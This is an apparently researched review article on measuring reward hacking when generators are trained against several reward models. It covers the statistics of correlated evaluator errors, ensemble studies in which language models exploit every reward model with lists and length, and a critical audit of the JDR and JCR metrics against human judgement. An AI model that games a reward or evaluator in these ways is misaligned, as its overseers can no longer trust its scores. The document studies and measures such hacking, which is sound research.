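The quality lost is at most the gap between the two errors, which can grow with the number of candidates, n. Afrin and Shihab assume that z has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Then, apart from the prompt offset, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, and the average quality lost is at most twice that bound.

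With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and four evaluators, v is 0.625, and the upper limit on overstatement for n = 32 is 2.08. Infinitely many evaluators with the same correlation would lower the limit only to 1.86, while four independent evaluators would lower it to 1.32. Raising n from 32 to 1,024 multiplies each limit by 1.41. The actual overstatement can be much smaller than these limits.

Selection of this kind can also produce a very high JDR without improving quality. Suppose all outputs are equally good and the K rewards share their errors completely, so they rank outputs identically. The baseline makes one image per prompt, and the "optimised" system makes n images with the same generator and keeps the highest scorer. The baseline's image outscores all n of the others with probability 1/(n + 1), so JDR is n/(n + 1), which is 97% for n = 32.

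Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse than best-of-n because the generator changes. Afrin and Shihab extend their limits to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything that has happened so far. Repeated training can move the generator towards outputs that the evaluators systematically overrate, which breaks this condition, so the limits no longer apply.

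### Reward-model ensembles

Detailed studies of training language models against a group of reward models, called an ensemble, first appeared in 2023. Their results looked contradictory at the time, but errors shared by the reward models explain much of the difference.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and five smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores:

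- the mean;
- the lowest score, which resists hacking as long as one member does not overrate the output;
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each prevented the true reward from falling, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the mean did not prevent this when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

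*Helping or Herding?*, published two months later by Eisenstein and colleagues, used human preferences instead. They pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but disagreed much more about the outputs of a generator trained to score highly on one of them. Ensembles helped. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the win rate as scored by a larger reward model was 85.3% with the average single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one shared pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five separate runs.

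But some hacks worked on every member of the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the generator's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, but became shorter and dropped numbers in another that rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the outputs so far from the preference data that all members extrapolated in the same wrong way.

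Part of the contrast probably comes from the labels. In Coste and colleagues' setup the labeling errors were random, while real preference data contain regularities, such as a slight bias toward longer summaries, that every reward model can learn and exaggerate. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement can do little about an error that all the models share.

More recent results fit the same pattern. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible panels of five reward models on school maths problems with checkable answers. With 32 candidates per problem, averaging all five models reduced overstatement by 0.107 compared with single models, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. But the chosen answer was correct only 2.8 percentage points more often, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No more complex way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain mean at choosing correct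 answers. Only 3% of the generator's attempts were correct, so these differences rest on few correct answers.

### What outside signals of quality would add

Getting past the identification limit requires information about quality from outside the panel. A single outside signal is of limited use because its noise can't be distinguished from an error the evaluators share. Suppose the signal equals q + η, where η is noise with variance τ². Subtracting it from an evaluator's score, after removing the offset, leaves e_j − η. The same η is then in every evaluator's estimated error and adds τ² to the estimated variance of the average.

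A second outside signal solves this if its noise is independent of the first signal's noise and of the evaluators' errors. One estimates the error of the average once with each signal and takes the covariance of the two estimates. The noise terms have nothing in common, so they drop out:

Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z).

In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. With a noise variance of 1, the estimate was 1.626 from one signal and 0.623 from two.

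Two such signals are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families that were not in the panel. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the two signals tended to disagree on the kind of task that has no answer key. An outside reference may also share the panel's biases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much it does, but every real panel tested failed the preliminary check that the estimator depends on.

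Human raters are a better candidate. If quality means the average opinion of some population, choosing two people from it at random makes their deviations from that average independent. This would take many raters, all rating the outputs on the same scale as the evaluators.

Afrin and Shihab turned the two-signal estimate into a certificate, an upper limit on the quality lost by best-of-n selection that holds with a stated probability. They applied it to maths problems, using 80 pairs of candidates, with the correct answer as one signal and a reward model as the other. The certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, combining rule and n, because the limit always equalled the largest possible loss. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They calculate that shrinking the allowance to the size of the variance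 would take around 100,000 pairs.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Latent-class methods, which go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimate each evaluator's accuracy without any labels. They treat the true label of each item as a hidden (latent) class, and they get around the identification limit by assuming that the evaluators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Under this assumption, evaluators can agree more often than chance only because they are tracking the truth, and the amount of agreement shows how well they track it.

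Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set out the calculation for evaluators that label each output good or bad. Let θ be the share of outputs that are really good. Let d_j be the share of good outputs that evaluator j passes minus the share of bad outputs it passes, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for a guesser. Under independence, the covariance between the verdicts of evaluators j and k is

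c_jk = θ(1 − θ) d_j d_k.

With three evaluators there are three such covariances, and combining them isolates one evaluator at a time:

c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃ = θ(1 − θ) d₁².

If the covariances are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.075, the left side is 0.16. Another statistic, which measures how all three verdicts vary together, gives θ. If θ is 0.5, then d₁² is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 and d₁ is 0.8. Two evaluators are not enough, because they provide only three observable numbers for five unknowns.

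The method finds the hidden class that best explains the agreement between evaluators, which may not be quality. For example, three image rewards that respond almost only to saturated colour would agree strongly. The calculation would then yield high accuracy estimates for all three, but these would measure how well they detect saturation.

Optimisation makes the independence assumption fail even if it held before. Suppose two evaluators each wrongly pass 10% of the baseline's bad images, independently. After training, the generator exploits both evaluators, and each wrongly passes 50% of the tuned model's bad images, still independently. In an equal mixture of bad images from the two models, each evaluator passes 30%, so if their errors were independent across the mixture, 9% of the images would pass both. The actual figure is 13%, the average of 1% and 25%. The excess agreement comes from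 the hacking, but a latent-class method would attribute it to accuracy.

Error rates can differ greatly between sets of outputs. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three language models that judged whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18–48% among the longest.

When judges are correlated, the practical results are mixed. In Kohli's main test, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote, but it did slightly better on another dataset. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error in estimating θ rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as the dependence between three judges grew.

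Some newer methods try to relax the assumption of independence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the tendency of judges to vote alike. This can stop redundant votes from counting in full, but it replaces one assumption about the errors with another, and one cannot establish from the votes alone that the new assumption separates quality from shared error. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop independence altogether because language models share so much of their training. Their method gives a range of possible answers, which narrows only with externally validated accuracy figures.

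Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit whenever the budget allows. The evaluators' scores are used to predict the human judgment of every output, people judge a random sample, and the average gap between the two on that sample is used to correct the overall estimate. For example, the scores might predict that people would prefer the tuned model's image on 80% of 1,000 prompts. If people then judge 100 randomly chosen prompts and prefer it on 60, where the scores predicted 80, the estimate drops by 20 percentage points to 60%. The corrected estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the evaluators are, as long as the sample is random and no prediction uses the human label for the same output. Better evaluators only make it more precise. In the simulation with correlated judges, auditing 10% of the outputs kept the average error below 0.01 throughout.

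## The image-generation study that introduced the two rates

Almost all the published evidence on how JDR and JCR behave in real training comes from one study, which Ba and colleagues released in May 2026 and published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted to explain why a generator trained on several rewards still hacks them, and to offer a training method that prevents it. They used the two rates as their main evidence that the method worked.

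### The set-up

Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo turns noise into an image in a few steps, and this study used four. Ba and colleagues froze the generator's original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts what the model does. They updated the adapter directly by backpropagating the rewards through the last two steps. They trained on 5,000 prompts from a subset of the Pick-a-Pic data.

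The four rewards were CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. Ba and colleagues call the first two weak and the last two strong, because ICT and HP agree with human preferences more often. Members of the same team developed both ICT and HP. JDR₂ covers only ICT and HP, while JDR₄ and JCR₄ cover all four rewards.

They compared their method with four kinds of training:

- single-reward training, with one model for each reward;
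- weighted training on all four rewards, with four different sets of weights;
- merged models, known as "reward soup", which blend the adapters of the four single-reward models after training;
- training towards the best scores found for each prompt, but without the optimal transport step described below.

### Is a single target to blame?

Ba and colleagues start their explanation of hacking with the fact that prompts differ in how high a good image can score. For example, good pictures of a sunset might reach 0.9 on some reward, while good pictures of a grey stone reach only 0.6. If training pushes every image towards 0.9, the generator may be able to get the stone there only by making it garish.

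Their formal version considers the acceptable images for a prompt, and calls the highest weighted sum of rewards among them S. A global target C combines the highest values of each reward over all prompts. The argument has four steps:

1. Because the maxima differ between prompts, C is higher than S for some prompts.
2. Training minimises C − (w₁R₁ + … + w_K R_K), which pushes the weighted sum past S.
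3. At least one reward then exceeds the highest value that any acceptable image reaches on it.
4. The image's quality falls below that of every acceptable image, so it meets the definition of a hacked image.

The first step is sound, but the second has a problem because C is a constant in this loss. Changing it from 10 to 20 adds 10 to the loss of every image without changing the direction of training, and neither would using a separate constant for each prompt. Training would push the sum up even if all prompts had the same maximum. The target's value would matter only if training stopped or reversed on reaching it, as it would if the loss were the squared distance from the target.

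The third step does not follow from the second. Suppose two rewards each have a weight of 1, and the acceptable images score (3, 1) and (1, 3), so S is 4. An image scoring (2.5, 2.5) has a higher sum, but neither of its rewards exceeds 3. The step would hold if training raised the sum to C, because reaching C for such a prompt requires at least one reward to exceed its own maximum.

The last step comes close to assuming the conclusion. S is the highest sum that any acceptable image reaches, so an image with a higher sum is unacceptable by definition. The argument depends on whether such images exist and whether training finds them, and Ba and colleagues assume both. Their proposition reasonably describes how hacking might happen, but it does not prove that a shared target causes it.

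In theory, the maxima are taken over all acceptable images for a prompt. Nobody can list all of those, so Ba and colleagues estimate the maxima from 50 images made by the untuned generator. An image that scores higher than all 50 may be hacked, or it may be better than anything the untuned generator produced.

### The proposed method

The method first builds a Pareto frontier for every training prompt. It keeps the score lists from the 50 images that no other image's list dominates. This step took two hours, about 12% of the total training time.

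Training then moves new images towards the frontier by optimal transport, a mathematical technique that here matches images to frontier points so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible. Suppose the frontier consists of (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the generator makes images scoring (2, 0) and (0, 2). The squared distance from (2, 0) to (3, 1) is 1² + 1² = 2, while the squared distance to (1, 3) is 1² + 3² = 10. Each image is therefore matched with the frontier point that scores higher on the same reward, and training reduces the distance that remains. A simpler method, which Ba and colleagues used as one of their comparisons and called separate constraints, aims for the best value of each reward separately. Its target in this example would be (3, 3), which none of the 50 images reached.

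Every 100 steps, GPT-4o looks for visible faults in the images and names the reward most likely to have caused them. The system drops that reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. After the system dropped HPS, training continued without trouble until step 600, when the images became pixelated and lost detail. The system then dropped CLIP and returned to step 500, leaving only ICT and HP.

At step 800 the method switched to what Ba and colleagues call the online strategy. The generator makes many images for the same prompt, and each image moves towards all the others that dominate it. The optimal transport calculation is simple here because a single starting point allows only one plan. If all the targets count equally, the cost is the average squared distance to them. The targets' scores also rise as the generator improves. The earlier stage was meant to keep scores below the estimated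 maximum for each prompt, but nothing does so in this stage, so protection against hacking depends on ICT and HP being reliable.

Earlier work had already selected images by Pareto dominance. *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained an image generator on the Pareto-optimal images in each batch. *Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) combined selection from the Pareto frontier with rewards converted into approximate win rates. Ba and colleagues added the separate frontier for each prompt, the transport step and the removal of rewards during training.

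### Main results

The test prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public collection. The weights are listed in the order ICT:HP:CLIP:HPS, all figures are percentages, and the last column is JDR₄ minus JCR₄.

| Training | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ | JDR₄ − JCR₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT alone | 20.59 | 7.66 | 10.17 | −2.51 |
| HP alone | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 | 9.62 |
| CLIP alone | 23.77 | 8.09 | 9.07 | −0.98 |
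| HPS alone | 20.77 | 8.03 | 3.06 | 4.97 |
| Weighted 1:1:1:1 | 26.59 | 12.68 | 3.19 | 9.49 |
| Weighted 2:3:2:3 | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 | 10.85 |
| Weighted 2:2:3:3 | 26.23 | 12.62 | 2.76 | 9.86 |
| Weighted 4:4:1:1 | 29.53 | 12.44 | 3.74 | 8.70 |
| Merged 1:1:1:1 | 27.02 | 11.15 | 3.74 | 7.41 |
| Merged 1:1:4:4 | 25.37 | 11.15 | 3.31 | 7.84 |
| Merged 3:2:1:4 | 26.29 | 10.85 | 3.19 | 7.66 |
| Merged 3:2:0:0 | 26.10 | 10.85 | 3.31 | 7.54 |
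| Prompt bounds, weighted sum | 29.84 | 13.66 | 3.49 | 10.17 |
| Prompt bounds, separate constraints | 28.25 | 10.78 | 6.68 | 4.10 |
| Proposed method | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 | 14.71 |

The proposed method has the best figure in every column. Ba and colleagues report that it leads the best competitor by 11 percentage points on JDR₂, 3.4 on JDR₄ and 0.2 on JCR₄. Human raters also preferred its images to those of every model they compared it with.

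Ba and colleagues do not report the rates for an unchanged model, but the model trained on CLIP alone gives a rough idea of them. Its win rates on the four rewards are all between 46.8% and 52.6%, so it barely differs from the baseline on these measures. Its JDR₄ is 8.1% and its JCR₄ is 9.1%. By this estimate, the proposed method's JDR₄ is about twice the no-change value, while HPS training left JDR₄ roughly at the level expected by chance. Training on ICT alone produced more joint collapses than joint dominations.

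HPS training also shows why a low JCR can mislead. HPS was the first reward the system removed for visible damage, and training on it alone lowered CLIP on 63% of prompts and HP on 58%. Yet its JCR₄ of 3.06% is among the lowest in the table, because the HPS score rose on 88.3% of prompts and none of those images could count as a joint collapse.

One comparison almost directly tests the claim about a shared target. The weighted-sum version of the prompt bounds gives each prompt its own target but leaves out the transport step. Its JDR₄ is 13.66%, against 13.42% for the best ordinary weighted training, and its JCR₄ is slightly worse. Separate targets alone made almost no difference, which is expected if the target is only a constant in the loss.

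The proposed method did not improve every reward. Its CLIP win rate was 43.6%, so the CLIP score fell on more than half the prompts. Its HPS win rate was 61.7%, compared with 86.0% for the best weighted training. But it had the highest average on each of three evaluators that none of the models had trained on. PickScore rose from 22.74 for the baseline to 22.82, ImageReward from 1.150 to 1.181, and a predictor of aesthetic ratings from 6.28 to 6.36. These gains are small, and HPS training had nearly the same averages on ImageReward (1.179) and the aesthetic predictor (6.34).

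Ba and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different reward-training method, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward. JDR₄ rose from 9.24% with weighted training to 13.54% with the proposed method, and JCR₄ fell from 7.45% to 4.72%. These results support the proposed method, although the comparison includes only one weighted model.

The merged models may be weak baselines. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MapReduce LoRA* that merging adapters only once misses much of the possible gain. They trained separate adapters briefly, merged them into the generator and repeated this several times, which gave better combinations of rewards than merging once.

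### Which part of the method matters

Ba and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. "Offline" in the table means training towards the frontiers built in advance.

| Version | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ | JDR₄ − JCR₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 34.07 | 7.35 | 7.23 | 0.12 |
| Offline with reward removal | 38.54 | 14.89 | 4.29 | 10.60 |
| Online only | 21.51 | 9.38 | 4.04 | 5.34 |
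| Without optimal transport | 18.15 | 10.78 | 6.68 | 4.10 |
| Full method | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 | 14.71 |

Adding reward removal to the offline stage doubled JDR₄, from 7.35% to 14.89%. The final online stage added another 2.2 points. With all four rewards in training, the frontiers and optimal transport produced almost as many joint collapses as joint dominations, and did worse than ordinary weighted training on both four-reward measures. Most of the improvement in JDR₄ therefore seems to come from dropping CLIP and HPS, even though JDR₄ still includes both rewards.

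This makes it important that none of the weighted models was trained on ICT and HP alone. If a plain weighted sum of those two rewards did as well as the full method, the frontiers and the transport step would be unnecessary. The merged model with weights 3:2:0:0 uses only the ICT and HP adapters, but merging is a different procedure, and there is reason to doubt that row's results.

*Strong Reward Only*, which the ICLR machine-learning conference lists, appears to be another version of the same study. Its abstract has the same two rates, 11% gain and win rate of nearly 80% with human raters. But it attributes hacking to unreliable reward models and does not mention different maxima for different prompts. The results of removing parts of the method fit that explanation better than the one about a shared target.

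### Do the joint rates add anything to the win rates?

The checks below are simple arithmetic on the percentages from Ba and colleagues, who did not publish these checks themselves. If winning on ICT were unrelated to winning on HP, JDR₂ would be the product of the two win rates. The table compares that product with the reported JDR₂ and gives the lowest joint rate that the two win rates allow.

| Training | ICT win rate | HP win rate | Product | Lowest possible | Reported JDR₂ |
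|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT alone | 56.99 | 36.83 | 20.99 | 0 | 20.59 |
| HPS alone | 50.12 | 41.67 | 20.89 | 0 | 20.77 |
| Weighted 1:1:1:1 | 51.10 | 52.08 | 26.61 | 3.18 | 26.59 |
| Weighted 2:2:3:3 | 50.43 | 56.56 | 28.52 | 6.99 | 26.23 |
| Separate constraints | 49.45 | 57.23 | 28.30 | 6.68 | 28.25 |
| Proposed method | 56.43 | 85.23 | 48.10 | 41.66 | 47.98 |
| HP alone | 52.45 | 90.26 | 47.34 | 42.71 | 36.15 |

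For the proposed method, the product of the HP and ICT win rates is within 0.12 points of the reported JDR₂. Apart from the model trained on HP alone, thirteen models allow this comparison. The difference is within 0.75 points for nine of them, and the largest is 2.3 points, for the model weighted 2:2:3:3. So JDR₂ adds very little to the two win rates in this study. It mostly reflects the HP win rate, because the ICT win rate stays between 49% and 57% whatever the training, which makes JDR₂ roughly half the HP win rate. Ranking the models by JDR₂ therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by HP, which scores the picture without using the prompt.

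JDR₄ adds somewhat more than JDR₂ and is better evidence for the proposed method. If the method's four win rates were independent, their product would give a JDR₄ of 12.9%, but the reported figure is 17.1%. This 4.2-point excess is larger than for any other model where the calculation is possible.

JDR₂ also favours the proposed method by design, because it covers only ICT and HP, the two rewards that the method kept training on to the end. The weighted models had to raise CLIP and HPS as well. JDR₄ is a fairer comparison because it includes CLIP and HPS, although the proposed method did train on them for part of the run before dropping them.

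### The 11-point gain

The headline gain of 11 points on JDR₂ is measured against the runner-up, the HP-only model, whose score of 36.15% is below the minimum consistent with its win rates. The exact relation between win rates and joint rates would give this model an impossible JCR₂ of −6.6%.

Every percentage in the main results corresponds, within rounding, to a whole number of prompts out of 1,632. The HP-only model's reported JDR₂ corresponds to 590 prompts, but given its win rates, that count would have to be at least 697.

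If the win rates are right, the true JDR₂ for HP training is between 42.71% and 52.45%, so the proposed method could lead by at most 5.3 points or trail by as much as 4.5. Estimating JDR₂ as the product of the win rates, which works well for the other models, gives a lead of only 0.6 points. If the joint rate is right and a win rate is wrong, the 11-point gain could be correct. The figures may be inconsistent because they come from different checkpoints of the same training run.

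The 3.4-point lead on JDR₄ looks more reliable. It represents 279 prompts against 224 for HP training. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the lead. The lead could still come from random variation in training. Each row probably describes one trained model, since averages over several runs would not normally all correspond to whole numbers of prompts.

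There is much less behind the improvement in JCR₄. A fall from 2.57% to 2.39% means 39 joint collapses where the best weighted model had 42. A difference of three images is far too small to separate the methods. Ba and colleagues also varied ε, a setting that controls how widely the transport plan spreads its matches. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 gave a JCR₄ of 3.50%, worse than eight of the fourteen comparison models. (Several figures in that test do not fit 1,632 prompts, so it may have used a different set.)

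### Other inconsistencies

The version "without optimal transport" has the same JDR₄ and JCR₄ as the separate-constraints model in the main results, which suggests that they are the same model. But its JDR₂ is 18.15% in one place and 28.25% in the other. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because it does not correspond to any whole number of the 1,632 prompts, while the higher one corresponds to 461 prompts and almost equals the product of the win rates. Correcting it would cut the apparent contribution of optimal transport to JDR₂ from 30 percentage points to 20.

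The results for the merged 3:2:0:0 model are also hard to explain. It should contain nothing from the HPS-trained adapter, yet it beats the baseline on HPS for 83.2% of prompts, while the two models it combines do so for only 48.7% and 57.3%. Its HP win rate is 53.9%, although one of those two models reaches 90.3%. Merging adapters can have unexpected effects, but these results look much more like those of the other merged models, all of which include the HPS-trained adapter.

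The average CLIP scores are hard to reconcile with the per-prompt results. The baseline averages 0.337 and every tuned model averages at least 0.350, but only the model trained on CLIP alone beats the baseline on CLIP for more than half the prompts. After HPS training, the average CLIP score is 3.8% higher even though CLIP fell on 63% of prompts. Very large gains on a minority of prompts could produce this pattern in one model, but that is less plausible for nearly all of them. A simpler explanation is that the baseline's average came from a different set of images or prompts.

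None of this shows that the method fails. The scores for each prompt would resolve most of these questions, but there seems to be no public code or correction. The abstract on the ICML site still gives the 11% gain.

### Use by other researchers

No independent team appears to have adopted JDR or JCR. Researchers working on the same problem mostly use other measures based on Pareto dominance. Chen and colleagues plot each model's average rewards and look for models that no other model dominates, which doesn't evaluate individual images. *POCA Pareto Optimal Curriculum* (2026) pools the images from all the methods under comparison and finds the Pareto front of the whole pool. This compares the methods directly, whereas JDR compares each one only with a shared baseline, but adding another method to the pool can change the result.

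## Whether the joint rates agree with human judgement

To validate JDR and JCR, someone would have to ask people about individual images and check whether they like those counted as dominations and dislike those counted as collapses. No published study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from Ba and colleagues and several other teams, who ran preference tests of whole models alongside their automated scores.

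### The human study

Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare pairs of images for 300 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection. Each pair had one image from the proposed method and one from one of seven alternatives, in random order. The annotators preferred the proposed method to the untuned generator in 76.34% of comparisons. They preferred it to the six trained alternatives in 61.29% (HP alone) to 79.57% (the model weighted 2:3:2:3) of comparisons. The "near 80%" in the abstract is the highest of these seven results.

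People's preference for the method's images supports the method but hardly tests the joint rates. Ba and colleagues don't report whether the preferred images were the ones that dominated the alternative's image. People may have liked the method's images for another reason, such as the early removal of a reward that was damaging the images.

The sample also seems smaller than the description suggests. All seven percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 93, such as 57 for the HP-only model and 74 for the 2:3:2:3 model, but none corresponds to a whole number out of 300 prompts. If each figure is based on 93 comparisons, the margins of error are about nine points. The method would still beat every alternative, but the interval for HP training, 51% to 71%, would barely exclude 50%.

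### Comparing the rates with people's preferences

Six of the alternatives have both joint rates and a human result, so we can check whether the models fall in the same order on both. Ba and colleagues did not make this comparison.

| Model | JDR₂ | JDR₄ | JCR₄ | People preferred the proposed method | Implied win rate over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 | 61.29 | 67 |
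| Separate constraints | 28.25 | 10.78 | 6.68 | 68.82 | 59 |
| Prompt bounds, weighted sum | 29.84 | 13.66 | 3.49 | 73.12 | 54 |
| HPS alone | 20.77 | 8.03 | 3.06 | 74.19 | 53 |
| Merged 1:1:1:1 | 27.02 | 11.15 | 3.74 | 74.19 | 53 |
| Weighted 2:3:2:3 | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 | 79.57 | 45 |

All figures in the table are percentages. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how often people would prefer each model to the baseline. The HP-only model's odds of beating the proposed method were 38.71 to 61.29, or 0.63, and the baseline's were 0.31. The HP-only model's odds of beating the baseline should therefore be 0.63/0.31, or about 2 to 1.

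A higher JDR goes loosely with a better-liked model. The rank correlation is about 0.5 for JDR₂ and 0.4 for JDR₄. Most of this comes from the HP-only model, and without it the correlations drop to 0.15 and −0.10. (The doubtful JDR₂ for that model makes no difference, because any value its win rates allow would still be the highest of the six.)

People tended to prefer the models with a higher JCR₄ (rank correlation about 0.8), although a higher JCR₄ is supposed to indicate a worse model. The 2:3:2:3 model has the lowest JCR₄ of the six and five times as many dominations as collapses, but people liked it least, slightly less than the untuned baseline.

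HPS probably explains much of this. The more often a model beat the baseline on HPS, the less people liked it (a rank correlation of −0.8). But heavy training on HPS keeps JCR₄ low even when it harms the pictures, as with the HPS-only model. The win rate on HP alone agrees with people's preferences better than either version of JDR does, with a correlation of 0.8.

Six models are too few to settle whether the joint rates agree with human judgement. A random ordering of the models would track people's preferences as closely as JDR₂ does, in either direction, about 30% of the time. For JCR₄ the figure is about 4%, which is stronger evidence, but less so because several measures were tried on the same six models. The human ordering is also uncertain. Assuming 93 independent comparisons for each figure, only the HP-only model is clearly better than the baseline, and the implied 45% for the 2:3:2:3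 model could be anywhere from 29% to 62%. People always compared a model with the proposed method, so comparisons among the other models are indirect. The joint rates also come from different prompts (PartiPrompts).

A smaller piece of evidence supports the same conclusion about JCR. Ba and colleagues tracked 50 images per checkpoint for a single prompt, and human experts saw reward hacking from step 200, which they attributed to HPS. Between steps 100 and 500, average ICT rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and HP rose slightly, while CLIP fell from 0.29 to 0.16 and HPS from 0.256 to 0.224. The experts could see the damage, but the average scores were mixed, and JCR does not count mixed outcomes.

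### Scores and people in other studies

The clearest conflict between reward scores and human ratings comes from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPS with five methods, including two of their own, Direct-Align and SRPO. Five trained annotators per prompt then rated images from 500 prompts as excellent, good, pass or fail.

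| Model | Aesthetic predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (baseline) | 5.867 | 22.671 | 1.115 | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 5.903 | 22.975 | 1.195 | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 5.729 | 22.932 | 1.178 | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 6.022 | 22.803 | 1.218 | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 6.032 | 23.030 | 1.223 | 0.294 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 6.194 | 23.040 | 1.118 | 0.289 | 29.4% |

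ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align had higher average scores than the baseline on all four reward models, three of which were held out from training. But people gave each of them fewer excellent ratings than the baseline. SRPO, which people liked far better than anything else, didn't raise HPS.

Adding a different kind of evaluator would not have fixed this. Scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the right objects appear, fell for all five trained models. They started at 0.678 and dropped to 0.585 for DanceGRPO and 0.665 for SRPO. With GenEval included, even the most-liked model would have had a mixed result.

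These are averages, so they don't show how many images gained on all four rewards. The share of excellent ratings also leaves out the rest of the scale, and the gaps between 5.3% and the lower figures are small. SRPO's lead is too large to be noise, but the annotators' criteria included realism and rich detail, which Shen and colleagues designed SRPO to improve.

In other projects, the scores agreed with human judgement. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a reward model with separate scores for prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, and trained an image generator on all four. All four average scores rose on 400 held-out prompts. Professional annotators then compared the trained generator's images with the baseline's on the same prompts, without knowing which model had made which image. The share they judged better exceeded the share they judged worse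 by 41.3 percentage points, a win rate of about 71% if ties count as half.

This is the best example of several training rewards and human ratings improving together. However, all four scores come from one model trained on the team's own annotations, which followed a detailed rubric, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared definition of quality.

Ban and colleagues tested their tuned generators on Arena, a site where users vote between images without knowing which models made them. The tuned FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points, which corresponds to people preferring it to the baseline about 60% of the time. For the final version trained with Arena's own reward model, one AI judge gave a win rate of 66.0% and another gave 57.2%. A second generator, Ideogram 4, gained 19.5 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, while the same judges gave 55.3% and 62.3%. Both judges correctly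 favoured the tuned version of each generator, but each overestimated one of the win rates by six percentage points or more.

Ban and colleagues did not hold a live vote on the models they had trained on a preference reward alone. Hacking was most likely in those models, and the two AI judges disagreed about whether one of them beat the baseline (50.7% against 41.7%).

People also report ties far more often than automatic scores produce them. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tuned a video generator, people preferred the tuned model in 29% of comparisons and the baseline in 17%, and called the other 54% ties. The automatic evaluator VideoAlign left only 11% undecided. Among decided cases, the two had similar preference rates for the tuned model, 63.0% for people and 59.9% for VideoAlign. JDR and JCR ignore the size of a change, so they may count many pairs that look equally good to people.

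Some human studies are too small to show much about whether the joint rates agree with human judgement. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) used eight evaluators and 30 prompts to compare three trained models, but not the untrained one. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one author judged each of 30 prompts once. With 30 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is 18 percentage points.

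Nearly all this evidence comes from teams testing their own methods, so it covers successes more fully than failures. Still, Shen and colleagues' results show that several rewards can improve together while people's ratings get worse.

### Human judgement as a standard

Human preference is the best available standard, but a rate could differ from it for reasons that have little to do with quality. Without a ground truth, researchers usually check human labels by measuring how much more independent raters agree than they would by chance. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before treating the labels as a shared standard.

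Image preferences are close to that limit. ImageReward's annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, and Shen and colleagues cite 59.7% for the data behind HPS v2. If both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so these figures correspond to coefficients of about 0.30 and 0.19.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from pairs of images that people scored similarly. Jin and colleagues' reward model picked the image people preferred in 89.6% of pairs, and in 98.9% of the pairs where the human scores were far apart. The rest of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste. Adding raters can help measure those differences but can't remove them.

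Even identical images can get different votes. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) collected ten judgements per prompt from a crowd service that returns thousands of responses within minutes. In one setting, two versions of the method produced exactly the same images but got different results against the baseline because the votes differed. Including such duplicates on purpose is an easy way to measure this noise.

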